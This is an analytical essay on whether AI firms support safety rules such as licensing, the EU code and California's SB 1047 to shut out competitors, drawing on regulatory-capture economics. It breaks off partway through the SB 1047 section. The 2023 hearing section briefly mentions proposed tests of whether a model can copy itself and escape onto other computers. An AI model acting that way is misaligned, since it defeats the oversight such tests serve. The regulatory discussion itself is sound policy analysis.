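# Do AI Companies Back Safety Regulation to Shut Out Competitors?

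## What the accusation says and how it can be tested

Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have proposed or adopted safety rules for the most capable AI models, and several companies that build those models have supported some of the rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Supporters say such rules set a minimum standard that the market would not supply. Critics suspect that the companies want the rules because they hold back competitors. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a case against writing new statutes for each new technology, law professor Dickinson (2026) says that large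 technology firms help to write the rules meant for them and so "convert public fears into private moats".

The usual name for this is regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the industry it governs instead of the public. Economists and political scientists have argued for half a century about what counts as evidence of it.

### Capture, and what it takes to show it

The modern argument starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". (Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".) Stigler wanted to know why a powerful industry would ask the state for rules when it could ask for money. US oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher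 prices, and refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But the cash would have attracted new refiners, and the existing ones would have had to share it with them. So Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier to start since the board's creation in 1938.

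According to the same article, small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to do well when officials hand out favors. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. This fits badly with the popular version of the theory. So a law that spares small companies may still be a product of industry politics.

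Stigler also thought that the purpose of a law could be deduced from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this habit has done a lot of damage. Every policy moves money around, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. They cite an economist's account of US limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large mills had complied, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist concluded that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. The economist may be right, but inertia or broad public support for the limits could also explain why the mills stopped asking.

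Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove capture, they require an account of the public interest that could be proven wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and industry action effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. They think the airline board comes closest to meeting this standard, but even there they find proof of the industry's actions and intent elusive. They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real cases. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where industry influence has made a rule worse but the public still benefits from it.

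### How a costly rule can pay

None of this explains why a company would welcome a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, give the mechanism. They model a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. A rule raises everyone's costs. The fringe firms respond by producing less, which lets the dominant firm charge more or sell more. The rule pays if, at the dominant firm's original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost:

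$$\frac{\Delta MC_F}{1+\frac{1}{1-\sigma}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_s}} > \Delta AC_D$$

Here ΔMC_F is the increase in the fringe's cost of making one more unit, and ΔAC_D is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. The dominant firm's market share is σ, and ε and ε_s measure how strongly buyers and fringe firms respond to price. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market and both responses equal 1. The denominator is then 3, so a rule that adds $3 a unit to rivals' costs raises the price by $1. The dominant firm gains only if its own costs rise by less than $1 a unit. If they rise by $2, it loses, even though its rivals' costs rise by more. The formula also implies that when a firm already holds most of the market, raising the fringe's costs increases the price only slightly.

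Safety paperwork doesn't fit this version very well, because most of its cost is fixed. Writing a risk framework costs about the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, and it adds nothing to the cost of serving one more. A fixed cost instead drives some small firms out of the market and keeps others from entering. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, and they work out the range over which raising fixed costs is also profitable. Coate and Kleit doubt the whole theory. In a Federal Trade Commission working paper, they checked it against two well-known antitrust cases, found that neither met its requirements, and concluded that it was valid on paper but of extremely limited use in practice.

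Companies rarely get such rules alone. The economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), described joining a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations and finding that industry representatives did not always oppose the expensive ones. Some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. His title comes from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, gain a day without competition. Politicians can satisfy both groups with one easily administered law, and the Baptists give them a public reason to pass it. The think tank R Street has applied the story to AI, with AI safety advocates as the Baptists. But one company can play both parts, since its founders may believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and also sell AI. Yandle's story also doesn't establish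 whether Sunday closing was a good law.

### Three charges under one name

People who accuse AI companies of capture may mean any of three things. Entrenchment is the charge that a rule protects established firms by making it harder for rivals to enter or grow. Dilution is the charge that the industry got a weak rule adopted, or a strong one softened, so that companies have to do very little. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they think it describes the most alarming recent cases better than entry barriers do. Insincere motive is a charge about the company rather than the rule, namely that the company says it cares about safety but really cares about its market position.

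Most of the public argument has been about entrenchment, but *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found that specialists worried more about dilution. In its 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of the concern was that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those three experts played it down. One said that regulatory barriers to entry are irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that developers had no reason to build such barriers because they had yet to commercialize their products, which they have since done. The sample is small, and the interviews date from early 2024, before any of the laws in question was in force, so they are better evidence of what experts feared than of what happened.

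A leak in October 2026 showed how much the charges can differ. *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and the company was soon on the defensive, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Safety advocates complained that the bill did too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, and read it as a sign that business interests had won out over safety concerns, which combines the charges of dilution and motive. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that lawmakers had asked to see the company's published proposals in legislative language and that the draft left out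 some of what the company would like to see passed.

So the same industry is accused of wanting rules that are too heavy and rules that are too light. Both can be true, because a rule that demands little of the company backing it could still entrench that company. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed, a former congressional staffer, suggested that a large company may want to turn its current practice into law because it would then have nothing new to do, while its competitors would have to spend money to catch up.

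The charge about motive is the easiest to make and the least useful, because a company that profits from a rule may be backing a good one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes remarks by the economist Sam Peltzman, who observed that having to prove new drugs safe and effective burdens small innovators far more than established firms, and that the 2010 Dodd-Frank rules for safer banks led many small banks to exit. Either set of rules may still be worth having on balance. Carpenter and Moss go further and allow that a rule written entirely for the industry's benefit can leave the public better off than no rule.

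Sincerity also proves little, because a developer that fears catastrophe can still misjudge which risks matter or treat its own familiar procedures as the obvious standard. If self-interest disqualified a speaker, it would disqualify many of the accusers too. Wei and colleagues doubt that some companies are sincere when they talk about regulatory capture, and one of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups.

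### A fixed cost of $2 million

The details of a rule matter more than its backers' characters, as a comparison of three firms shows. Suppose compliance costs every covered developer $2 million a year, regardless of size.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

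Without an exemption, the smallest firm's burden relative to its revenue is 1,000 times the largest firm's. This is the disadvantage alleged in the entrenchment charge. With the exemption, the smallest firm pays nothing and has a slight cost advantage over the other two.

The exemption also creates a jump in cost at the threshold. A firm pays nothing with revenue of $499 million, but at $500 million it pays $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue. If it keeps 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it has to reach $510 million to make up for that cost. At $500 million, its relative burden is also 20 times that of the $10 billion company. Any remaining entrenchment therefore hurts mid-sized challengers, which are arguably the competitors an incumbent has most reason to fear. A $2 million cost is probably too small to change anyone's plans. If the cost were $20 million, the firm would need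 another $100 million of revenue to make up for it, and staying below the threshold might start to make sense.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of what an AI company can afford. A startup with $10 million in sales may have raised a billion dollars from investors, and the 20% figure is misleading for that firm.

### Training compute, and three kinds of duty

AI laws often set thresholds based on training compute, either instead of revenue or alongside it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text in the training data), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the 10^25 at which the EU presumes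 "systemic risk" and well below the 10^26 that several US texts use.

Lawmakers would prefer to regulate by capability, but nobody can measure that reliably before a model exists. Training compute is a workable substitute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, developers can estimate it before training begins, and large training runs are so expensive that a high threshold exempts nearly everyone but a few rich companies.

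The stand-in gets worse with time. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover a much broader range of models, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Many thresholds written before developers learned to build "reasoning" models would also have missed those models, although they were plainly at the frontier, because they were made by adding a large second round of training, based on trial and reward, to an existing model. Ball would rather regulate the company than the model.

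A rule's requirements matter at least as much as which companies it covers. A transparency rule requires a company to publish or report its safety practices, but lets it release a model without permission. An audit rule requires a check by an outsider. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate, for instance, would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, and it has put Anthropic at odds with other big technology firms, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before it trains or releases a model. Of the three, licensing is closest to what Stigler had in mind, because whoever grants the permission controls entry. An audit can come close to a license if a bad result blocks release.

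Voluntary schemes need the same scrutiny. Ball proposes that government authorize private bodies to certify developers who opt in. Certification would protect those developers from liability when customers misuse their models. Developers could operate without certification, but any that could not afford it would face lawsuits that their certified rivals would not.

### Five questions for each rule

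The charges of entrenchment and dilution are hard to judge in general and fairly easy to break into questions about a particular text.

1. Whom does it bind? A rule that covers only the companies asking for it can hardly burden their rivals today, though it may catch them as they grow.
2. Is the cost fixed, or does it grow with size? A fee of 0.1% of revenue would take $10,000 from the smallest firm in the table and $10 million from the largest, the same share from each.
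3. Does anyone control entry? A regulator, a licensed auditor or a certifying body that can delay a release has a power that incumbents might try to influence. A duty to publish a document creates no such power.
4. Does it require more than its backers already did? If not, dilution is the natural suspicion. The rule may still do some good, by binding companies that did less or by stopping its backers from quietly abandoning the practice.
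5. What did each company lobby for? It has to be each company, because the industry does not act as one, as the Massachusetts dispute shows. It also has to be the amendments and private meetings as well as the public endorsement. Wei and colleagues report that many firms which support AI regulation in public are much less supportive of it in private.

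## The 2023 proposals to license advanced AI

The accusation became common in AI politics in 2023, after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to license companies like his own. He testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Also testifying were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had founded AI companies and become a critic of the industry. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

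### What Altman asked for

Altman opened by suggesting licensing and testing requirements for models above "a threshold of capabilities", according to a rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023). Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and audits by independent experts.

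Altman discussed where to set the licensing threshold with Senator Jon Ossoff. He thought training compute would be the easiest measure, though the number would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to base the threshold on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the license for much more powerful future systems, "not for what these models are capable of today".

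Altman offered smaller companies lighter regulation but never promised them a full exemption. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman said that "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google", and on the few others in the lead. He didn't want to slow down startups or open-source projects, and he warned against a burden that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company couldn't. But he added that small developers would still have to "comply with things", because a smaller model can also do great harm.

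The risk of regulatory capture came up at the same hearing. Marcus, who supported an agency, warned that it might do nothing real while "we just keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed letting injured people sue instead. IBM's Montgomery didn't want a new agency either, and argued for rules on particular uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators.

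Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control the technology. Altman expected only a few to be able to build the most capable models, and he saw benefits as well as danger in that, because there would be fewer developers to watch. A licensing agency could easily come to think the same way, so this exchange should worry anyone who fears entrenchment more than the talk of startups reassures them.

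Altman told the senators that he held no equity in OpenAI. But the company had a clear commercial interest, since it sold access to closed models and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it. Mollman (2023) reports in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had said in March that competition was then a more salient reason than safety for keeping the company's work closed.

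### The licensing paper

In July, 24 researchers published the most detailed version of the idea, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed rules for "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Eight of the researchers listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, and a ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper notes that its authors did not necessarily agree with every claim, and that their employers did not necessarily endorse it.

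"Frontier AI Regulation" discusses licensing as the last and most restrictive of several tools, after safety standards, duties to report to regulators, voluntary certification, and a supervisory authority that can fine companies for breaking the rules. It reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. According to the paper, licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. As a first way to identify the models to regulate, it suggests looking for training runs larger than any before, and mentions 10^26 operations, a figure that several US texts later adopted.

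"Frontier AI Regulation" describes two kinds of license. A developer would need a deployment license to release a model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. A development license would be required earlier, before or during training. The paper acknowledges that licensing at this earlier stage is less common, but it cites experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and US rules on possessing dangerous pathogens.

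The same paper raises many of the objections to its own proposal. It warns that regulators who know less than the companies they oversee are prone to capture. It adds that even an expert regulator can increase the power of incumbents, and says lawmakers should actively combat this. Its suggestions include waiting periods before officials take industry jobs, staff rotation, independent expertise, and subsidies to help small organizations comply.

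### From application to revocation

Neither Altman nor the paper wrote out a full procedure, but the parts they describe fit together roughly as follows.

A developer whose planned model crosses the threshold applies to the agency for a development license. It might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents, and has assessed the risks of the training run. A new company has to hire security staff and lawyers, which an established lab already has, before it has anything to sell. When certification came up again in 2026, amid a dispute over a "DMV for AI" and powers to block models, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed to the same gap and added the leading labs' government relationships as another advantage.

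The developer then gathers evidence by testing the model for dangerous capabilities and for whether it reliably does what its users intend, and gives outside experts enough access to check. In 2023 there was no settled list of tests. Anderljung and colleagues describe the existing methods as largely "qualitative and bespoke", so companies that had been through the process would have held much of the knowledge of how to satisfy a reviewer. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, and Altman told Hawley that he wanted to build on the standards the company had developed for that purpose. Those standards may have been good, but OpenAI could already meet them.

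The agency then decides whether and how the developer may release the model. In the paper's example, a model with no severe risks needs no further restrictions, and a model whose severe risks nobody can reduce stays unreleased. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer might release the model under close monitoring for perhaps 12 months. If the model has severe risks but also safe uses, the developer might have to check customers' identities and limit their ability to retrain it. These two middle categories leave the agency a lot of discretion, and a company that deals with the agency every few months will probably benefit more from that discretion than a first-time applicant.

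An entrant may lose the most from delay, because it has no earlier model to sell during the review. Suppose every new model waits six months, and an incumbent and a startup each spend $10 million a month. The incumbent can sell its previous model during the review, while the startup has to raise another $60 million before its first sale. The startup also can't tell its investors when the review will end, unless the law sets a deadline. Since the wait is the same for both companies, it doesn't lengthen the startup's lag behind the incumbent.

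Finally, the agency can revoke the license. Senator Lindsey Graham liked this part best, because a company that might lose its business has a reason to follow the rules. A startup with one model may have to close if it loses its license, while a large developer can fall back on its other products.

A subsidy can pay for tests and lawyers, but it can't solve two other problems for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These developers can't check the identity of people who run copies on their own computers, and they can't withdraw a model after release. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good, but they want developers to be able to pull a model back quickly. One way they give to do this is to hold off on open release until it appears safe.

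### The critics and what they had invested

The critics' case centered on open models. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Andrew Ng (2023), who had co-founded Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, wrote that some companies that would rather not compete with open source were exaggerating the risks of AI, and that this gave legislators cover for rules that would hamper open source. He told an Australian newspaper that fear of extinction had been "a weapon for lobbyists" (TechNewsWorld, *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). Ng's letter names no company and cites no document, so it is evidence of what a well-connected insider believed rather than proof of what the labs intended. Ng also had a stake, as the letter ends by promoting a course made with a portfolio company of his investment firm, AI Fund.

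In a post that Futurism quoted, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Meta's strategy relied on its open Llama models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, so a rule against open release would have hurt Meta more than the three companies whose leaders he accused. But LeCun repeated the charge against Anthropic while he was reportedly preparing to leave Meta, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, which is some evidence that the view was his own. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already made a similar accusation in 2025.

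The venture capitalists spoke more about startups. In June 2023, Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz warned of chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In September, Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, got a conference audience in Los Angeles to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Mollman reported both remarks, along with Gurley's main example, Tropos Networks, a company Benchmark had invested in whose equipment could supply free city-wide wireless internet. Gurley said hundreds of mayors were interested until Verizon and Comcast got bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect their business. As Gurley tells it, this is a clear case of entrenchment, but the companies were asking for protection and had little or no safety argument. He also said AI incumbents were spreading a negative message about open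 source because "it's their biggest threat". Fortune (2023) noted that Benchmark promotes itself as an investor in AI startups.

A broader group signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which warns that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition. It does not reject regulation, and it acknowledges that open models carry risks. Its more than 1,800 signatories included people from Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, AI Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, all of which had a financial stake in open models or AI startups. Mozilla also was putting AI into its products and had set up an AI lab. But commercial interest does not explain well why the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa signed.

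The fullest reply to the licensing paper came from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, who had given feedback on the paper. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail or backfire. He distinguishes defending society from empowering society to defend itself, and thinks licensing would concentrate power in ways that can't last. His objection doesn't assume bad faith, because even a sincere regulator could leave the most powerful models in very few hands.

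Elon Musk disagreed with Ng, saying that the risk lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars and "not some startup in a garage" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He had launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months earlier. If he was right, a high licensing threshold would exempt most of the startups the critics were worried about, and the remaining dispute would mainly be about large open models like Meta's.

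### Lighter duties in Europe

Altman was calling for regulation in public, but OpenAI had been lobbying for a lighter version of the EU AI Act. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, drew on European Commission records and a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to officials in September 2022. The draft law put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI feared that all its general-purpose models would be classed as high-risk by default. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI argued in the white paper. It opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also asked for exceptions in education and employment, so that uses such as drafting a job description would not count as high-risk.

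OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and placed a shorter list of duties on "foundation models", roughly the general-purpose models that OpenAI and its rivals were building. It is hard to say how much of this was due to OpenAI, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

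The episode fits dilution much better than entrenchment. A company that wanted high barriers would have had little reason to oppose strict duties on general-purpose models, because smaller developers would have found those duties harder to meet. OpenAI also asked to be allowed to make safety updates without first waiting for a long official assessment, the sort of delay that a license creates.

Altman's two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can think GPT-3 is fairly harmless and a future system dangerous. But both were convenient for OpenAI, because under either one the heaviest duties would not have applied to anything it was then selling.

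Critics such as Ng wanted governments to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models alone. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in Brussels for something close to this, asking that the strictest duties fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes. Many of those companies are smaller than the ones that build the models, so a rule on applications can favor incumbents too.

Two years after his first Senate testimony, Altman returned and instead urged a hands-off approach, as did executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Fortune (2025) reported his concern that ill-considered rules would slow America down. If OpenAI had proposed licensing to shut out competitors, it abandoned the plan just as its competitors were multiplying. Licensing may equally have been a sincere proposal that OpenAI dropped once the politics changed.

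### Two kinds of airline permit

US airlines are the standard example of an industry that used permits to keep newcomers out. They are a useful example because for forty years a new interstate airline needed two kinds of federal permission.

The first was economic. Under a 1938 law, an airline had to convince the Civil Aeronautics Board that "public convenience and necessity" required its service. Airlines already flying in 1938 received certificates more or less automatically and could then oppose later applicants. The board also controlled fares. Stigler criticized this system for letting in no new trunk carriers.

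The second permission, for safety, has come from the Federal Aviation Administration since 1958. An airline has to show that its aircraft, crews and maintenance meet federal standards. After 1978, Congress phased out the economic controls on entry but kept the safety certificate, and many new airlines followed. Even before 1978, Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest in Texas had to meet federal safety rules but didn't need the board's certificate, because each flew within a single state. Both grew and charged less than the airlines the board protected.

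So a market can require prior safety approval and still attract many new companies. The airline market was closed because the agency that set prices also decided whether the public needed another competitor. None of the 2023 AI proposals included price setting or a test of public need, and when Anderljung and colleagues list air travel among the industries that require licenses, they mean safety licenses. The AI proposals would also have exempted developers below a threshold.

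An AI licensing agency in 2023 would have had wide discretion. Aviation authorities can check a wing against decades of engineering data, but this agency would have had to judge unfamiliar models with immature tests. The public would have blamed it for a disaster but hardly for a company that never got started. If the agency also believed, as Altman suggested, that a small number of developers is easier to monitor, it might gradually have started judging whether the country needed another lab instead of whether a model was safe. Precise standards, published reasons and a right of appeal would have made that less likely, but most of the standards did not yet exist.

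### The case for asking first

The argument for prior approval is that some harm can't be undone. Anderljung and colleagues describe three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and users sometimes find them only after release. Safeguards fail because people keep finding ways around them. Capabilities also spread. Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. If that model had been able to help someone make a biological weapon, a fine would have come too late. Thieves can also take a model before its release, so Anderljung and colleagues think a deployment license alone might not be enough.

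Hawley's alternative was lawsuits, which would not give any agency control over which companies enter the market. The threat of a $100 billion judgment might make a company careful, and courts can compensate victims and deter others, but they too act only after the damage. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and he preferred a review before release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration conducts for drugs.

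Supporters can accept most of the capture objection and still defend licensing. Training the most advanced models already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023. A license that added $2 million to a $50 million training run would raise the cost of entry by 4%, which is unlikely to decide who competes. Delay can cost far more than paperwork, as the $60 million example shows, so a startup would gain more from a firm deadline for licensing decisions than from a waived fee. Some capture might still be worth tolerating if the license prevents a catastrophe that lighter rules would not. Critics then have to show either that a lighter rule would also prevent it or that the danger is too remote to justify licensing. They could make the second argument in 2023, since Anderljung and colleagues themselves thought that existing models did not yet appear to have the capabilities they feared.

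Deadlines and subsidies won't help an open-weight developer, whose business is to give its models away, if the agency decides that a model is too dangerous to release openly. The rule is then meant to keep that model off the internet, and the developer's closed competitors gain from it whether or not they lobbied for it. Ng and LeCun called this regulatory capture because they thought the danger was exaggerated, but if the danger is real, the decision is ordinary safety regulation.

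## California's vetoed SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Venture capitalists had warned that the bill would hurt startups and help big technology companies, but most of those companies opposed it too.

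The bill changed a great deal between February and August, and people often argued about different versions of it. Some claims that were true of the June text were no longer true of the version that reached Newsom.

### What the final text required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied only to "covered models". Until 2027, a new model would have been covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model (one trained further on additional data) would have been a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the numbers of operations but not the dollar amounts, except for inflation.

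The dollar amounts matter because computing gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price then halves, a developer can use 2 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million, so the effective threshold doubles. Dean Ball's worry that a fixed threshold will eventually catch small firms therefore applies much less to SB 1047 than to a law that counts only operations.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to cover testing, safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on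 critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable, but the developer made that judgment itself and did not need permission to release the model.

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. A senior executive would also have signed an annual compliance statement, and the developer would have had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

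The bill would have let the state attorney general sue for damages and civil penalties. The main penalty would have applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill capped this penalty at 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so for a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a developer to comply before any harm occurred.

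Much of this depended on whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", which would have been judged partly by comparing its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. That would have put pressure on a careless lab, but a court would also have compared a newcomer with companies that had been writing protocols for longer. An established lab could have influenced the standard just by publishing its own protocol.

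### What changed over the summer

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) summarized the bill for a hearing on June 18. The table compares the bill's text from June and July with its final text.

| Subject | June–July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
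| Executive's signed statement | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Auditor's role | In the June text, a certificate needed before release from 2028 | A yearly audit that does not decide release |
| When a fine-tuned model counts as new | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
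| Shutdown duty | Covered models, and modified copies the developer controls | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| Prices | Public, uniform price lists for access to models and computing | Dropped |

The fine-tuning floor and the removal of the perjury clause addressed complaints from startups and their investors, while the narrower shutdown duty addressed complaints from open-source developers. Dropping the new division and limiting penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger were mainly concessions to companies the bill would have covered.

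The change to audits got less attention than the others, but it may matter most for competition. The June text would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The committee insisted that the bill created no licensing regime, but a certificate required for release comes close to a license. The final bill dropped this control over who could enter the market.

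The bill's pricing section would have required developers that sold access to covered models to post uniform prices, and prohibited "noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or access. It was the part of the bill aimed most directly at market power. Anthropic asked legislators to delete it as unrelated to catastrophic risk, and they did. Anthropic's argument was reasonable, but the deletion also suited any large developer that wanted to negotiate prices privately.

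### Startups and the threat of prison

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in an August 2 letter that the bill would burden startups. The firm said that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million, and that several companies it had funded had raised more than that to pay for training. But the bill's threshold was based on the computing cost of a single model, and a company that has raised $100 million may spend it on several models, salaries and offices.

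Andreessen Horowitz also warned that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, it thought, probably GPT-4. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and these companies had trained their models from scratch. The threshold for a new model was more than three times as high. The firm was also wrong that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Even in June, the duties fell on a "developer", which meant someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the fine-tuning threshold.

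The fine-tuning rule did lack a minimum cost at the time. But if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the rule's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost $30 million to reach, so few startups would have reached it. The $10 million floor added in August changed nothing at that price, and would have mattered only once the price of computing had fallen by about two-thirds.

Wiener (2024) answered the investors on July 1 by saying that "startups aren't covered by the bill". This was true of nearly all startups, but the bill would have covered a few that were trying to catch up with the leading labs. It had no exemption for young companies, so a startup that spent $100 million on computing for a frontier model would have had the same duties as Google. Those few startups could probably have paid for the paperwork, though they might have found the legal uncertainty harder to bear.

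The prison claim came from the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". More than 140 companies signed its letter against the bill, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Wiener called the claim categorically false, because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, not just making a wrong prediction.

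Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was generally correct about purposeful conduct. Its better argument was that executives would have had to swear to the likelihood and size of future harms, which nobody could measure well. Nervous executives might have paid lawyers to list every danger they could imagine, and the public would have learned very little from the resulting document. This was a fair criticism of the draft, but legislators then removed the perjury clause, so anyone who repeated the prison claim after August was describing a deleted provision.

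Y Combinator had also said that companies outside California would be exempt from the bill and that courts might apply it to Google's search algorithm. The bill was not limited to companies based in California, and its computing threshold excluded ordinary software.

### Other people's fine-tunes

The complaint that developers would be responsible for other people's fine-tunes had more merit. Under the June text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result. If the fine-tuning used fewer operations, the original developer remained responsible, even for copies modified by strangers.

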